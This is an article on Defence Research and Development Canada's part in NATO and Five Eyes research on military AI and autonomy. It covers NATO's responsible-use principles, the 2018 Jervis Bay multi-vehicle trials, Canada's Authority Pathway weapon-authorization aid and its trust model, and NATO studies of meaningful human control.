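# Defence Research and Development Canada in NATO and Five Eyes research on AI and autonomy

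## DRDC, its two allied research networks and NATO's AI principles

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) is the science and technology organization of Canada's Department of National Defence. It does research for the department and the Canadian Armed Forces, advises them on technology, and also serves other government departments and the public safety community. About 1,400 people work at its seven research centres. Its chief executive is also an assistant deputy minister, so DRDC is part of the department rather than an arm's-length agency. It took its present form in 2000 but descends from the Defence Research Board, which the government created in 1947.

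Several of the centres work on AI and autonomy. The Toronto centre studies human factors, meaning how people perform, alone and in teams, with the equipment they have. Suffield, in Alberta, works on autonomous ground and air systems, and Valcartier, outside Quebec City, works on command and intelligence systems. The Centre for Operational Research and Analysis does quantitative studies for decision makers. The Department of National Defence's AI strategy (2024) describes one of that centre's projects. In 2018 the Royal Canadian Navy asked whether sensor data could predict breakdowns aboard its ships. The analysts took three years of readings from four systems, including the propulsion engine and gearbox, and separated normal readings from those that came before a failure. They trained autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input and so expose readings that break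 the usual pattern. The analysts could then predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 percent of the time, with some false alarms.

That was a Canadian project for a Canadian customer. DRDC also works with allies on AI and autonomy through two networks, which differ in size, in who makes the decisions and in how much of their written work is public.

### How the STO works

NATO member and partner nations do research together through the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO). Customers pay for the work at the STO's own maritime laboratory, while participants fund its other main programme, which is cooperative. According to *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), a survey from the office of NATO's Chief Scientist, nations or employers pay for the scientists they send. Canada therefore pays when a DRDC scientist joins an STO team.

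Each panel in the cooperative programme covers a field and runs its own programme of work. The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel is the important one for questions about people and machines, and its activities carry numbers such as HFM-330. The Science and Technology Board, which has members from the nations and is chaired by the Chief Scientist, oversees the panels and sets the general direction. In 2023 it approved a strategy for the cooperative programme up to 2030, according to the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *2024 NATO STO Highlights*.

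A typical line of research begins with an exploratory team, which spends about a year finding out whether a larger study is worthwhile. If it is, a research task group of national experts works on one question for three years, or longer if it runs late, and then publishes a report. Panels also hold symposia, which bring together more than a hundred people for three or four days, and smaller workshops for selected participants. A report's conclusions are those of the experts who wrote it. Granak and colleagues state that their survey does not represent the official position of NATO or of any government, and an STO report's findings do not become Canadian policy because someone from DRDC contributed to it.

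The reports have three levels of access. Some are open to everyone. Most of the AI work that Granak and colleagues cover is "NATO Unclassified", which, despite the name, requires a login that the STO gives only to its own staff and people from allied and partner nations. A minority is NATO Restricted or higher, and the website shows only the catalogue entries for those reports. Outsiders therefore see an uneven sample. The STO released a report on meaningful human control in January 2026, which the trade outlet GovConExec covered in *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, but outsiders can see only the titles of other studies.

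The volume of AI research is large. Granak and colleagues reviewed the STO's work from 2010 to 2021 under seven themes:

- advanced algorithms
- command, control, communications and computers
- "human-machine symbiosis"
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- training, modelling and simulation
- unmanned vehicles

Their annotated bibliography alone fills about 110 pages. Surveillance and reconnaissance accounted for a considerable part of the effort. The themes are only a rough guide to who studied what, because the survey places each activity under a single theme even when its report covers several, and because AI was often a means to some other military goal. Human-machine symbiosis is the theme closest to the DRDC work in later sections. The STO's researchers on that theme recommended that AI systems be explainable and that people and machines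 learn together. They also concluded that designers should verify and validate the human-machine team, which is harder than testing the machine alone.

Across all subjects, the STO counted more than 5,000 participants and more than 400 activities in 2024. By November 2026, NATO's *Innovation and technology* put the community at more than 6,000 scientists. These totals cover subjects from quantum navigation to military culture and do not break out DRDC's share.

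### How TTCP differs

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) has the same five members as the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their defence science organizations arrange the work among themselves. Standing groups, each responsible for a broad field and with narrower panels beneath it, keep up a continuous exchange. TTCP also sets time-limited "strategic challenges", which bring together people from several groups to work on a problem that all five countries share. These have included the Autonomy Strategic Challenge, which ended with field trials in 2018, and a later AI Strategic Challenge.

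TTCP publishes much less than the STO. Most of its reports stay within the five governments, and outsiders learn about the work mainly from conference papers and technical reports that the national laboratories release independently. Public knowledge of a TTCP project therefore depends heavily on which laboratory wrote about it.

Australia and New Zealand do not belong to NATO, so systems that the Five Eyes countries build together are not covered by a common set of NATO rules. Each country applies its own rules instead.

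### Autonomy, trust and assurance

The STO has no approved vocabulary for AI, and Granak and colleagues warn that its studies use the terms inconsistently. There is a similar gap at the political level. NATO defence ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan in October 2022, and its public summary lists a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are as something the allies still want to reach. This section therefore needs to define three words.

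Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. It comes in degrees and varies by function within the same machine. For example, a drone can fly its own route and still need a person's permission to release a weapon.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine when a failure would have consequences. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Assurance is evidence, from testing and analysis, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Trust does not always follow assurance, since a crew may rely on a system that nobody has tested properly, or ignore one with an excellent test record. NATO uses "trust" more broadly. Its autonomy plan covers trust in the technology, trust in operations and public trust, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

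### The six Principles of Responsible Use

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The strategy centres on six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to every type of AI application at every stage from development to use. Some allies already had national principles, and the six NATO principles serve as a baseline that leaves existing obligations unchanged.

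- Lawfulness: people must develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where they apply. This creates no new legal duty.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must exercise judgment and care, and a human must clearly be responsible for the outcome. The text leaves open whether that human is the operator, the commander or the developer.
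- Explainability and traceability: a system must be understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree, and reviewers must have methods for examining it. Verification and validation can take place at NATO or in the member state.
- Reliability: every application needs an explicit, well-defined use case, and testers must check its safety, security and robustness within that use case for as long as it stays in service.
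- Governability: a system must do what its makers intended and allow suitable interaction with people. Its users must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take active steps to minimize unintended bias in applications and in data.

Reliability is the principle closest to assurance in the sense above, and it demands the most in practice. To meet it in DRDC's ship-maintenance project, the Navy would have to state which ships and machinery the software is for, test it on those, and test it again after a refit changed the engines. It would also want the rate of false alarms, which the department's public account leaves out. A 75 percent success rate means little to an engineer who doesn't know how many healthy gearboxes the software will send for repair. Responsibility and governability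 raise questions about what the person next to the machine understands and can still change, which lead to the research on human-autonomy teaming and human control.

### The Data and AI Review Board and the 2024 revision

On 13 October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to establish a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO announced that the Board's first task would be to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. Each member nation nominates one person, who may come from government, universities, industry or civil society. NATO does not name the nominees in its public description of the Board, so readers cannot tell from it whether Canada's nominee comes from DRDC.

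The same description sets out how certification should work. The Board writes toolkits, including the standard, and the people in charge of AI projects in NATO's own bodies periodically assess themselves against the six principles. Once the standard exists, those bodies must comply with it. National governments can choose whether to use the toolkits. NATO also instructed the Board to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

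The Board first met on 7 February 2023 and started work on the standard, which was due by the end of that year (NATO, 2023; NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard*, 2023). Allied Command Transformation wrote of turning the principles into "concrete checks and balances". In May 2024, months after the deadline, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a slide presentation by an adviser at NATO headquarters, still listed standards, assessments and toolkits as the Board's tasks and mentioned no finished product.

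There is no sign that the standard has been completed since then. On a page updated on 30 November 2026, NATO calls the Board the focal point of its efforts to govern AI, and the timeline lists the start of work on the standard but no release. The nearest thing to a published result is a Data Quality Framework. NATO (2025) approved its public version in August 2025 and aligned it with the principles, but it is unclear whether the framework is connected to the Board. A standard may be circulating inside NATO, but nobody outside can test a system against it.

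Allied leaders endorsed a revised version of the strategy in July 2024, mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, code and images. The revision leaves all six principles unchanged and mostly adds practical measures. The list of intended outcomes grew from six to nine and now includes an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. This would draw on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, which had 182 such centres in 28 countries by March 2024. NATO also acknowledged that it needed a better grasp of which testers, laboratories and certifying bodies the allies have, and it named accountability in human-machine teams as a problem needing attention.

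In March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia launched its first test campaign for uncrewed systems. But the timetable is tightening, because in 2025 allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new products into their forces within 24 months. A research task group takes three years, so such groups cannot vet individual products at this pace. They will probably be used to supply methods and measures that faster testers can apply.

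### Canada's defence AI strategy

Canada published a defence AI strategy in 2024. The Department of National Defence wants to be "AI-enabled" by 2030, but describes its existing AI projects as fragmented, with each command working separately. The strategy requires that applications involving lethal force always keep a human in the loop. This requirement is firmer than NATO's six principles, which call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and clear human responsibility.

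The strategy has five lines of effort, and the NATO principles appear in the third, on ethics, safety and trust. The Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 3* cites them as an example of the international standards that Canada will keep developing and integrating with its allies. The department plans to write its own ethics principles rather than simply adopt NATO's six, with a risk framework and operating practices that cover an AI system from design to retirement. The amount of human involvement is to depend on the risk. Projects that use AI to support human judgment must justify and document the choice. The department also wants channels for countries to tell one another about accidents and unexpected system behaviour.

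Under the strategy, a new defence AI centre is to lead the work of turning the principles into departmental practice. It would cooperate with DRDC's research centres inside the department, and with Five Eyes and NATO partners on standards for responsible use. DRDC's role is to contribute, and its scientists can supply evidence about what makes a system safe to rely on.

### Are the principles too general?

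The wording of the principles gives some support to the objection that they are too vague to test and bind nobody. Three of the six rely on "appropriate" or "appropriately" without saying who decides what is appropriate, and the one on bias mitigation calls for steps but does not specify how much bias is too much. Two systems of very different quality could therefore both satisfy the text. *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, likewise describes the principles as a "general framework". In *Charting the way forward*, the Canadian peace research organization Project Ploughshares looked at the principles of Canada's allies and found that no specific blueprint for responsible military AI had yet emerged. For Ploughshares, the real test is what governments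 do afterwards. Canada's own defence department similarly complains in its strategy that most organizations with AI ethics principles have failed to explain how to put them into practice.

NATO answers that it always meant the principles to be general. It called them a foundation for more detailed practices, and it created the Board and the certification standard to supply the detail. This division is reasonable, since a rule precise enough to test a mine-hunting robot would be useless for a logistics program.

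The answer has two weaknesses. The planned standard covers process, so it would certify that a team followed the right steps but would not by itself show that the resulting system performs well. Also, only NATO's own bodies must comply, so a DRDC project would not have to unless Canada chooses to apply the standard at home. Both points are harder to judge because no standard has been published almost four years after work began. McDermid reaches a similar conclusion about bias in *Encoded Bias*, an opinion article for the NATO Association of Canada, where she finds that NATO still has no overarching standard for monitoring whether mitigation works. However, she points to a 2026 STO paper that proposes a way of assessing systems against all six principles. Researchers are therefore supplying some of the missing detail, but their proposals are not binding.

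### Canada and the NATO Innovation Fund

Canada moved closer to its European allies on defence technology by joining the NATO Innovation Fund, which the defence minister, David McGuinty, announced on 21 November 2026. It was the 25th ally to join and the first from North America. *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (Department of National Defence, 2026) put the Canadian contribution at more than 100 million dollars. The Business Development Bank of Canada manages the commitment, and the Fund's total now exceeds €1.1 billion (Dina, *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*, 2026). *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US* (Tucker, 2026) called the investment a pointed reaction to dwindling cooperation from the Trump administration. If the strain with Washington lasts, TTCP is probably more exposed to it than the STO, because the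 United States is one of only five TTCP members.

The Fund is a venture capital investor and has no part in running STO research. It invests in start-ups in fields that include AI and autonomous systems, and according to its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), the six principles guide its investing. The STO organizes research by scientists paid by the nations, and Canada took part in that work before it joined the Fund.

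## The five-nation autonomy trials and Canada's weapon-authorization aid

The Autonomy Strategic Challenge, a TTCP programme that began in 2014, tested whether one person could direct many uncrewed vehicles at once in the air, on land, at sea and under water. Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, explained in 2018 that such vehicles usually needed at least one operator each, at a purpose-built control station, so a larger fleet required more operators. DRDC's best-documented contribution was the Authority Pathway, a decision aid that takes a drone crew through the checks and permissions required before using a weapon. DRDC later cited the aid's reception in the final trial as support for IMPACTS, a general model of trust in machines.

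### From simulation to Jervis Bay

The participants prepared for the final trial through a series of events called Wizards. Smith and Biggs, in *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems*, describe these as simulated exercises, the last of them in Sydney in mid-2018. Earlier ones took place in Britain in 2016 and in Dayton, Ohio, and Portsmouth in 2017. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* quotes Jason Scholz, the challenge's Australian chair, as saying that the team also ran real vehicles in all four environments at the same time in June and July 2018.

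The last event, the "Wizard of Aus", was part of Autonomous Warrior 2018, an exercise held from 5 to 23 November at HMAS Creswell, a naval base on Jervis Bay in New South Wales. Australia's defence scientists led the trial under TTCP (SLDinfo, *Autonomous Warrior 2018*, 2019). More than 100 scientists from the five countries and eight research laboratories, including DRDC, worked on it. Autonomous Warrior also included an industry exhibition and exercises with equipment already in service, and the Australian Department of Defence (2018) called it the largest activity of its kind by western allies. (The British Army ran an apparently unrelated exercise under the same name that month.)

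### What Allied IMPACT let one operator do

The operator worked through a command system called Allied IMPACT (AIM). Its core was IMPACT, a system built by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, reported that IMPACT helped operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles in base defence. The operator gives a high-level command, called a "play" as in team sports, and the software chooses the vehicles and plans their routes.

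The allies then added other tools. A recommender watched for important events and proposed responses. A "narrative" tool used an animated human figure to brief the operator on the situation, with maps and images beside it. Another component checked each plan for conflicts over airspace, routes and communications, but the operator could ignore its warnings. Britain contributed MAPLE, which connects uncrewed vehicles to a warship's combat system, and a policy-management tool called COMPACT.

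Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay* described a scenario in which a suspect fishing vessel enters the bay and vehicles in the air, on the surface and under water gather intelligence on it. The crew throws weapons overboard during the pursuit, and underwater vehicles find and identify them, down to their serial numbers. With separate control stations, operators would have to coordinate all this by radio and chat.

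In a 2019 slide presentation, *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, the Australian defence scientists Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues reported that AIM enabled one operator to manage 17 vehicles, six of them real and the rest simulated. For safety, every vehicle stayed under the control of its own ground station while the AIM operator gave it tasks, and dozens of Australian military staff supervised the exercise. The trial therefore did not show that one person could replace everyone looking after the vehicles.

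### Why DRDC built the Authority Pathway

The Canadian aid began as part of a different project. Canada planned to buy a long-endurance drone that could carry weapons, and DRDC was advising on the control station and crew training. DRDC expanded a simulator from the US Air Force Research Laboratory to six crew positions and tested it at that laboratory in January 2015 with ten experienced Canadian military personnel. They formed two crews, with two people serving in both.

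After one day of training, each crew flew a simulated mission over a coastal city where insurgents were planning to attack a Canadian consulate. The crew had to watch the insurgents, guard a convoy, respond to a request for a direct strike and supply targeting information for a CF-18 fighter. An expert observer rated performance on five-point scales.

Both crews had gaps in their knowledge of the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may fire) and the law of armed conflict. One crew considered neither, and struck a target without checking for collateral damage beforehand or assessing the damage afterwards. The same crew kept its cameras on the fighter's target while attackers hit the convoy it was supposed to be watching. Participants suggested a shared screen showing which permissions the crew needed and which it already had. DRDC developed this suggestion into the Authority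 Pathway.

The observer recommended better training in doctrine, tactics and crew roles for future trials. The people who acted as pilots also commanded the crews, but their unit had not required them to command anyone, and they missed important discussions. A software checklist can remind a crew that it needs permission, but it helps much less when the commander isn't leading. The 2015 trial could not show how much of the failure an aid would prevent, because neither crew had one.

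### From identification to weapon release

Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, describe the later version, the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. Ming Hou and Geoffrey Ho worked at DRDC's Toronto centre and David Dunwoody served in the Royal Canadian Air Force. The aid divides an engagement into ten steps, which begin once the crew has found a person of interest and kept that person as a potential target. In outline, the crew must:

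1. confirm the person's identity and complete a checklist
2. ask the tasking authority, the higher command responsible for the mission, for permission to use force
3. estimate the collateral damage and, at the same time, plan the use of the weapon
4. report that it is ready and ask the authority for permission to release the weapon
5. mark the target with a laser, if the weapon requires it
6. release the weapon.

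Someone must keep the target in view throughout, and the crew can't fire until both requests are approved. The first is about whether force is justified against this person at all, and the second is about whether this particular strike, with this weapon and this expected damage, may go ahead.

Everyone involved sees a status display with completed steps in one colour and outstanding steps in another. Crew members can open a step to see its details, set reminders or ask a colleague to act. Only the crew commander can validate a checklist and send a request to the tasking authority, which can grant or refuse it. Refused requests come back with the missing or inadequate items flagged. Experimenters can use another view to mark events for later review, such as the moment the crew lost sight of the target.

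The steps change with the mission. If a drone is watching a suspect's routine and nearby troops come under fire, different procedures and rules of engagement apply. The aid is meant to detect the change from the drone's data, but the crew can also enter it by hand. The display then shows the new requirements.

### Dividing authority between crew and machine

DRDC decided what the software should do using a scale originally developed for crewed military aircraft. The scale runs from level 0, where the person has complete control, to level 5, where the machine does. The person and the machine share control at levels 1 to 4, with the machine's part growing at each level. Most of the aid's functions in the published example sit at level 2, where the software informs the operator when certain conditions arise, or level 3, where it proposes an action that the operator must authorize. The designers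 expected the decision to release a weapon to remain with people for the foreseeable future.

For example, a crew planning a strike on a house must check for civilians or friendly forces nearby. The software collects information from other systems, plots it on a map and alerts the crew to a friendly patrol moving down the next street. This is level 2, and a person still has to judge whether the area is clear. At level 3, the software can then work out possible next steps and display a checklist for an engagement that complies with the rules. The crew may choose to wait until the patrol has passed. If anyone changes a setting, the software prompts them for confirmation.

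DRDC's designers recognized several risks in this arrangement. Too many alerts could overwhelm a crew. People who grow used to alerts may hesitate to act on a danger the software has missed, a tendency called automation bias. Crews could also forget the procedures and be helpless when the system failed, or when they joined a multinational force that did not use it. The designers also thought radio and chat might sometimes work better when a response had to be almost immediate.

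Automation bias became a more serious problem as the aid developed. By the 2018 exercise, the aid was estimating collateral damage automatically from AIM's data feeds, and according to Hou and colleagues it stopped an engagement whenever that estimate failed. A false alarm delays the crew, who have to look again, but a false all-clear is worse. The patrol in the example might be missing from the map because its transmitter was broken, and a crew that had come to rely on the automatic estimate would have less reason to look for it.

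### The IMPACTS model

IMPACTS is a list of seven properties a machine should have in order to earn and keep a human partner's trust. Hou and colleagues say it guided the design of the Authority Pathway, and they match each property to features of the aid.

| Property | What it asks of a designer | What the Authority Pathway offers |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Give the machine the same goal as its partner, and let each see what the other is trying to do | A display of the next step, and ways for the crew and the authority to share their intentions |
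| Measurability | Let people observe and measure the machine's behaviour, so that they can judge it by its patterns | Completed checklists that the authority can inspect, and several views that users can compare |
| Performance | Make the machine consistent, fit for its purpose, low in errors and predictable | A fixed sequence that keeps the crew from firing before it has permission |
| Adaptivity | Let the machine adjust to changes in the person, the system and the surroundings | Steps, rules and views that change with the mission and the user |
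| Communication | Get the right information to the right person at the right time, in both directions | Requests, replies and automatic alerts |
| Transparency | Show what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects to happen | A display of which step has stalled and why the authority refused a request |
| Security | Keep the machine working as designed under accident or attack, and explain the protection to users | A check of each proposed strike against stored rules, with a refusal if it breaks them |

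The list works well as a set of questions for a design meeting, but it is less helpful when two properties conflict, because the model has no rule for choosing between them. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a system more when they could see how accurate its sensors were, but also had more work and took longer to decide. A crew under fire may not have that extra time.

The entry for security is the weakest match. Checking a strike against stored rules can catch a mistake or misuse of the system. But if an attacker falsified the positions of friendly troops, the aid would apply the correct rules to false data.

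An earlier version, in the September 2020 conference paper *IMPACT* (Hou, 2020), had six properties: intention, measurability, predictability, agility, communication and transparency. By January 2021, predictability had become one part of the broader "performance", "adaptivity" had replaced agility, and security was new. The six-part model was unrelated to the American command system of the same name.

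### The design and results of the 2018 trials

Seven military experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States took part in the evaluation. In six live trials, they watched an experienced AIM operator handle scenarios involving smuggling, the protection of a military unit and an attack on a base. In seven hour-long simulated trials, each with 35 tasks, they took turns at the controls. Observers recorded performance and asked the experts about workload, awareness, trust and usefulness.

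Pongracic and colleagues reported good average results. Operators completed more than 92 percent of the mission. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a question from the commander, and more than 95 percent of their answers were correct. Workload was acceptable, although operators dropped some less important tasks. Six of the seven experts saw great value in the concept for future operations, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. All seven expected it to speed up responses.

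Trust was less uniform. The experts rated AIM from 1 to 7 on seven dimensions, once after their turn at the controls and again at the end of the exercise. Pongracic and colleagues give no scores, saying only that the results for trust and teaming "varied somewhat", probably because the system was immature, the experts did not fully understand it, or both. An expert who withholds trust from an unfinished prototype may have judged it correctly, so the variation is not necessarily a bad result. To tell whether the experts' trust matched AIM's reliability, readers would need each person's ratings and a record of how reliably AIM performed for that person.

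Four of the seven experts named the Canadian aid among AIM's top three strengths, according to Hou and colleagues. One expert said it "takes a lot of stress away from the operator", and another liked that "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission". A third called it the most trustworthy part of the system.

Sources disagree about how many countries supplied the technology. Pongracic and colleagues count 22 components from 14 organizations in all five TTCP countries, and Defence Connect's *Defence to highlight future of unmanned operations at Autonomous Warrior 18* also credits all five with the technology in the command system. Hou and colleagues write of four nations, which Smith and Biggs name as Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. New Zealand's defence laboratory took part in the challenge and may have supplied something that the lower count leaves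 out, but no source lists the components by country. All the sources are consistent with a Canadian contribution.

### Does expert approval validate the trust model?

Hou and colleagues argue that the experts' approval shows the aid is useful and indirectly supports the model behind it. The claim about usefulness has some merit. AIM had 22 components, so it is meaningful that four of the seven experts picked the same one, and their reasons fit the aid's purpose. The experts were also experienced military users, who are harder to recruit than students and better placed to notice an unrealistic procedure.

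Still, seven is a very small sample. Even if the experts had been chosen at random from all similar officers, four out of seven would be consistent with about 18 to 90 percent of those officers sharing the view. Hou and colleagues also helped create what they were reporting on, and they chose which remarks to quote. None of the quotations is clearly critical, though one, "exemplary, with major enhancements", could mean that the aid still needed work.

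The trial conditions were also easier than those the aid is designed for. Defence Connect reported beforehand that the exercise would not demonstrate any weapons capability. The aid therefore controlled permission only for simulated strikes, and the casualties were also simulated when one expert said that it "prevented casualties". Weapon-engagement accuracy was the most relevant of the evaluators' listed measures for this aid, but Pongracic and colleagues published no figure for it.

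Published accounts of the trials also do not describe a comparison condition in which operators did the same tasks without the Authority Pathway, or with radio and a paper checklist. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was too complex to assess each technology separately on the experimental measures, including trust. The 92 percent figure therefore applies to AIM as a whole, and nobody can say what it would have been without the Canadian component. DRDC had earlier planned to test in its own simulator whether the shared display improved crews' awareness. Such a trial, with some crews using the aid and others not, would have tested the aid's contribution directly, but Hou and colleagues rely only on the 2018 exercise.

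In separate British experiments with MAPLE during the same period, researchers compared a high level of autonomy with one that experts considered realistic. Smith and Biggs, who wrote before the analysis was complete, report no statistically significant difference in overall performance, partly because operators were more comfortable with the lower level. Without this comparison, the researchers could easily have credited good performance to the more advanced software.

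The evidence for the IMPACTS model is weaker still. The trust questionnaire included items on reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. These cover performance and security well but leave out most of the IMPACTS list, including intention and measurability. Separate questions on teaming covered some of the others, such as adaptability, but they too concerned AIM as a whole. To test the model, DRDC would have to vary a property, for example by giving some crews a less transparent version of the aid, and see whether trust changed as predicted.

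Hou cited the 2018 exercise in support of the six-part list, and Hou and colleagues then cited it in support of the seven-part list, which adds security. Results used to support both versions cannot show whether security belongs in the model. The claim that the list guided the aid's design is also hard to check, because DRDC had the concept of the aid by 2016, four years before it published the six properties at that conference. An earlier form of the list may have guided the designers, or the list may partly describe what they had already built.

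Hou and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the exercise assessed the model "only indirectly" and that the seven properties need direct validation in trials with people. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that experienced users found a permission checklist helpful in a complicated simulation.

The fuller record is TTCP's final report on Allied IMPACT (TR-ASC-01-2020), by Bartik and 22 co-authors, including Hou. It should contain the trust scores and method details, but it may not be public, and outsiders have to rely on the Australian slides and DRDC's own account of its weapon-authorization aid.

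## NATO research groups on human-autonomy teaming and human control

The Authority Pathway covers a few minutes of a drone mission, from finding a target to releasing a weapon. The STO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel has worked for years on the broader question of how people can work with partly autonomous machines and still answer for what the machines do. A task group on human-autonomy teaming, HFM-247, came first. The HFM-300 symposium followed in 2018, then an exploratory team (HFM-ET-178), the HFM-322 workshop and a second task group, HFM-330, which spent about four years on human control. Another symposium, HFM-377, addressed human control in information warfare before HFM-330's report came out in January 2026.

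### HFM-247 and the machine as a teammate

In human-autonomy teaming, people and partly self-directing machines share a task, and roles can shift between them. NASA's Ames Research Center tested the idea in civil aviation for the NATO research group HFM-247. *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, a chapter for the group's summary report, describes a ground station where people follow airline flights and reroute them when something goes wrong. Software called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends where an aircraft should go.

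NASA researchers built the station on three principles. Communication runs both ways, so a dispatcher can give the planner information, such as a runway closure, as well as receive recommendations from it. The automation is transparent: the planner shows the reasons for ranking one airport above another. The interface is operator-directed, which leaves the person to decide how to divide the work. Participants did the job with and without these features, a comparison the Allied IMPACT trials lacked. The results pointed to possible disadvantages as well as advantages.

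*Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA presentation to the same group, explains that transparency lets people see the reasoning behind a recommendation. They can then calibrate their trust, which with a good design sometimes means lowering it, and concentrate their supervision where the machine needs it.

A dispatcher and a flight planner have the same goal, and there is usually time to replace a poor recommendation with a better one. With weapons, however, a crew may work smoothly with a machine that should never have been sent into a particular street, and good teamwork won't reveal that mistake. Trust was still one of the recurring concerns at the HFM-322 workshop, but by then the panel's central term was meaningful human control.

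### What "meaningful" adds to "control"

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. A 2021 UN report gave the debate some urgency by suggesting that a drone sent against militia members in Libya's civil war may have chosen its targets entirely by itself. Van Diggelen, a Dutch scientist who has chaired several NATO groups on the subject, begins a summary of his own research with this case.

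An operator who approves every target a machine proposes, with two seconds for each and no means of checking, is formally in the loop but controls very little. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that exclude such cases. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, changing its behaviour when they change. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who can control the system and is morally responsible for what it does. The operator doesn't meet the tracing condition in any useful sense, because he doesn't know enough to be responsible for the choice.

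*Meaningful human control* (2021) derives four properties for developers from this philosophy. The system needs explicit limits on the morally charged situations in which it may operate. People and machines need compatible representations of the task and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The machine's actions should be clearly linked to people who know that they are responsible. The third property is the most demanding for a military organization because it rules out blaming a junior operator for a decision the procurement office made earlier.

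### Why HFM-330 looks at the whole system

The HFM-330 task group treats control as a property of the whole system of people, machines and organizations, not of any single component. A stop button, for example, gives an operator control only if she has learned to recognize the machine's mistakes, isn't watching nine other machines, and has a commander who accepts that she will sometimes stop a mission unnecessarily. An engineer could find nothing wrong with the button even if none of these conditions were met.

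The group's report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), sorts control along three dimensions:

- When people exercise it: in real time, or beforehand.
- Who exercises it: a single person, or several people who share it.
- What they control: the behaviour directly, or indirectly through something else that shapes it.

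The report also distinguishes between kinds of AI, from planning and search algorithms through deep learning to generative AI, and adds distributed AI. The distinction matters because these kinds fail differently. An engineer can often predict what a route planner will do, but must rely much more on tests for an image classifier trained on examples, and those tests may not cover the conditions in the field.

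The group offers 17 possible methods for securing human control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, they range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organizations. Situational awareness is an operator's knowledge of events around her and how they are likely to develop. Researchers commonly measure it by freezing a simulation and asking the operator questions, such as where the nearest friendly patrol is. A good score is necessary for control but not sufficient, since an operator may foresee a mistake but be unable to stop it. An evaluator would therefore have to combine several methods, and the group says no universal solution exists.

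The group drew what it calls a "holistic bowtie model" to show how the methods relate. According to GovConExec, it connects human-machine systems with organizations, societies and larger systems such as Earth and space. The lower levels are the useful ones for a designer, and it is less clear what an engineer should do about the planetary level. For example, a measure of one operator's awareness applies near the machine and a training programme applies to the organization, but weak training can undo good work on operator awareness.

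An earlier paper, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), describes the design work in more detail. It treats control as a goal for every phase of analysis, design and evaluation, and as something that extends over time and across several people. It proposes "team design patterns", reusable outlines of how people and machines divide a kind of work. In one pattern a machine might hand every morally difficult choice to a person, and in another it might act alone within limits that a person has set. A design team can compare such patterns before anybody writes software. Van Diggelen and his co-authors tried some of their methods by imagining a future team of soldiers and robots on a search-and-rescue task, but did not run a field trial.

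### An armed robot in a tunnel

HFM-330's scenarios include an armed ground robot in a tunnel. The setting suits the study of human control because tunnels block radio signals, so a person outside may lose contact with the robot when it is most needed. The details that follow are hypothetical.

A unit sends a robot to search a tunnel where it believes armed fighters are hiding. The robot has a camera, a weapon and software that classifies people as armed or unarmed. Under the simplest rule, an operator must approve any shot. Sixty metres in, the robot loses its link to the operator, and its camera then shows a figure holding something long.

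If real-time approval is the only form of control, a robot that loses its link follows a default that somebody wrote months earlier. It may hold its fire, retreat until the link returns, or fire if its classifier is sufficiently confident. The programmer who chose the default and whoever approved it exercised prior control over this encounter, perhaps without thinking of it that way. HFM-330's first dimension draws attention to that decision so that the unit can make it deliberately, for instance by forbidding any shot without a live link.

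The second dimension shows that many people share control. Testers chose which lighting conditions and clothing to test the classifier on. The commander chose to send an armed robot when an unarmed one might have been enough, and an intelligence officer advised that no civilians were inside. If the long object turns out to be a crutch, the operator may be less responsible than any of them.

Indirect control offers easier remedies than improving the software. The unit could lay a cable behind the robot, warn people in the tunnel to come out first, or load non-lethal ammunition. Each of these would change the effects of a wrong classification without changing the classifier.

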